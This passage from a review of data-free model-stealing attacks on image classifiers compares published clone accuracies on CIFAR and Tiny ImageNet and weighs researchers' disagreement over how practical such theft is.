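Label-only attacks provide similar but inconclusive evidence. On CIFAR-10, Oliynyk and colleagues got 69.44% from an ImageNet-trained clone with 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, the prompted images gave Shi and colleagues' clone 45.5% for free. In both cases the queries were realistic pictures from Stable Diffusion. Features learned from photographs may be less useful for the odd textures that an untrained generator produces, and pretraining the clone doesn't improve the generator's own starting point. Running CaBaGE or MetaDFME with pretrained clones would show whether pretraining helps there,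 and would take little effort.

Such a test would need a victim whose classes are missing from the clone's pretraining data. Otherwise, the result would not be evidence about theft. All 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet come from ImageNet, so a clone pretrained on ImageNet has already seen labelled examples of every one. It might score well after learning little more than which of the victim's labels goes with which class. For the full ImageNet, the attacker could download an existing classifier without attacking the victim.

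### The dispute over practicality

The researchers who build these attacks disagree about how worrying they are. Beetham and colleagues write in the ethics statement of *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* that misuse is "not an immediate concern" because data-free methods are very limited in scaling to more useful or valuable problems. Nguyen and colleagues call model extraction "a severe threat", especially in its data-free form. Sanyal and colleagues describe their attack as effective and scalable based on its CIFAR-100 results, and they warn of adversarial examples in security-critical applications.

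Each group's results support its view. Beetham and colleagues' CIFAR-100 clone reached 9.77% accuracy, while Sanyal and colleagues' reached 72.83%. But the 72.83% depends on 10 million queries and a set of photographs closely related to the victim's training images. Accuracy falls to 43.56% when the photographs are replaced with drawn shapes, which any attacker could have, so the claim of scalability looks much weaker.

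Evidence since 2023 weakens Beetham and colleagues' case, at least for a hundred classes of small images. CaBaGE reaches 64.45% accuracy, more than six times their figure, with half the queries and no photographs. Their reasoning still holds for 200 classes, where the same attack reaches 15.36%. Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 clone is 21 points less accurate than its victim, and they concede that closing the gap with more queries would make the attack unprofitable and easier to notice.

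Part of the disagreement is about what the attacker wants. A rival who wants to sell a copy of a hundred-class service would need a clone close to the victim's accuracy, and no label-only attack without photographs has produced one. A much less accurate clone is enough for someone who only wants the victim to make mistakes. QEDG's clone worked for this at 22.32% accuracy, though the pixel changes in that test were large and the attacker could rarely choose which mistake the victim made.
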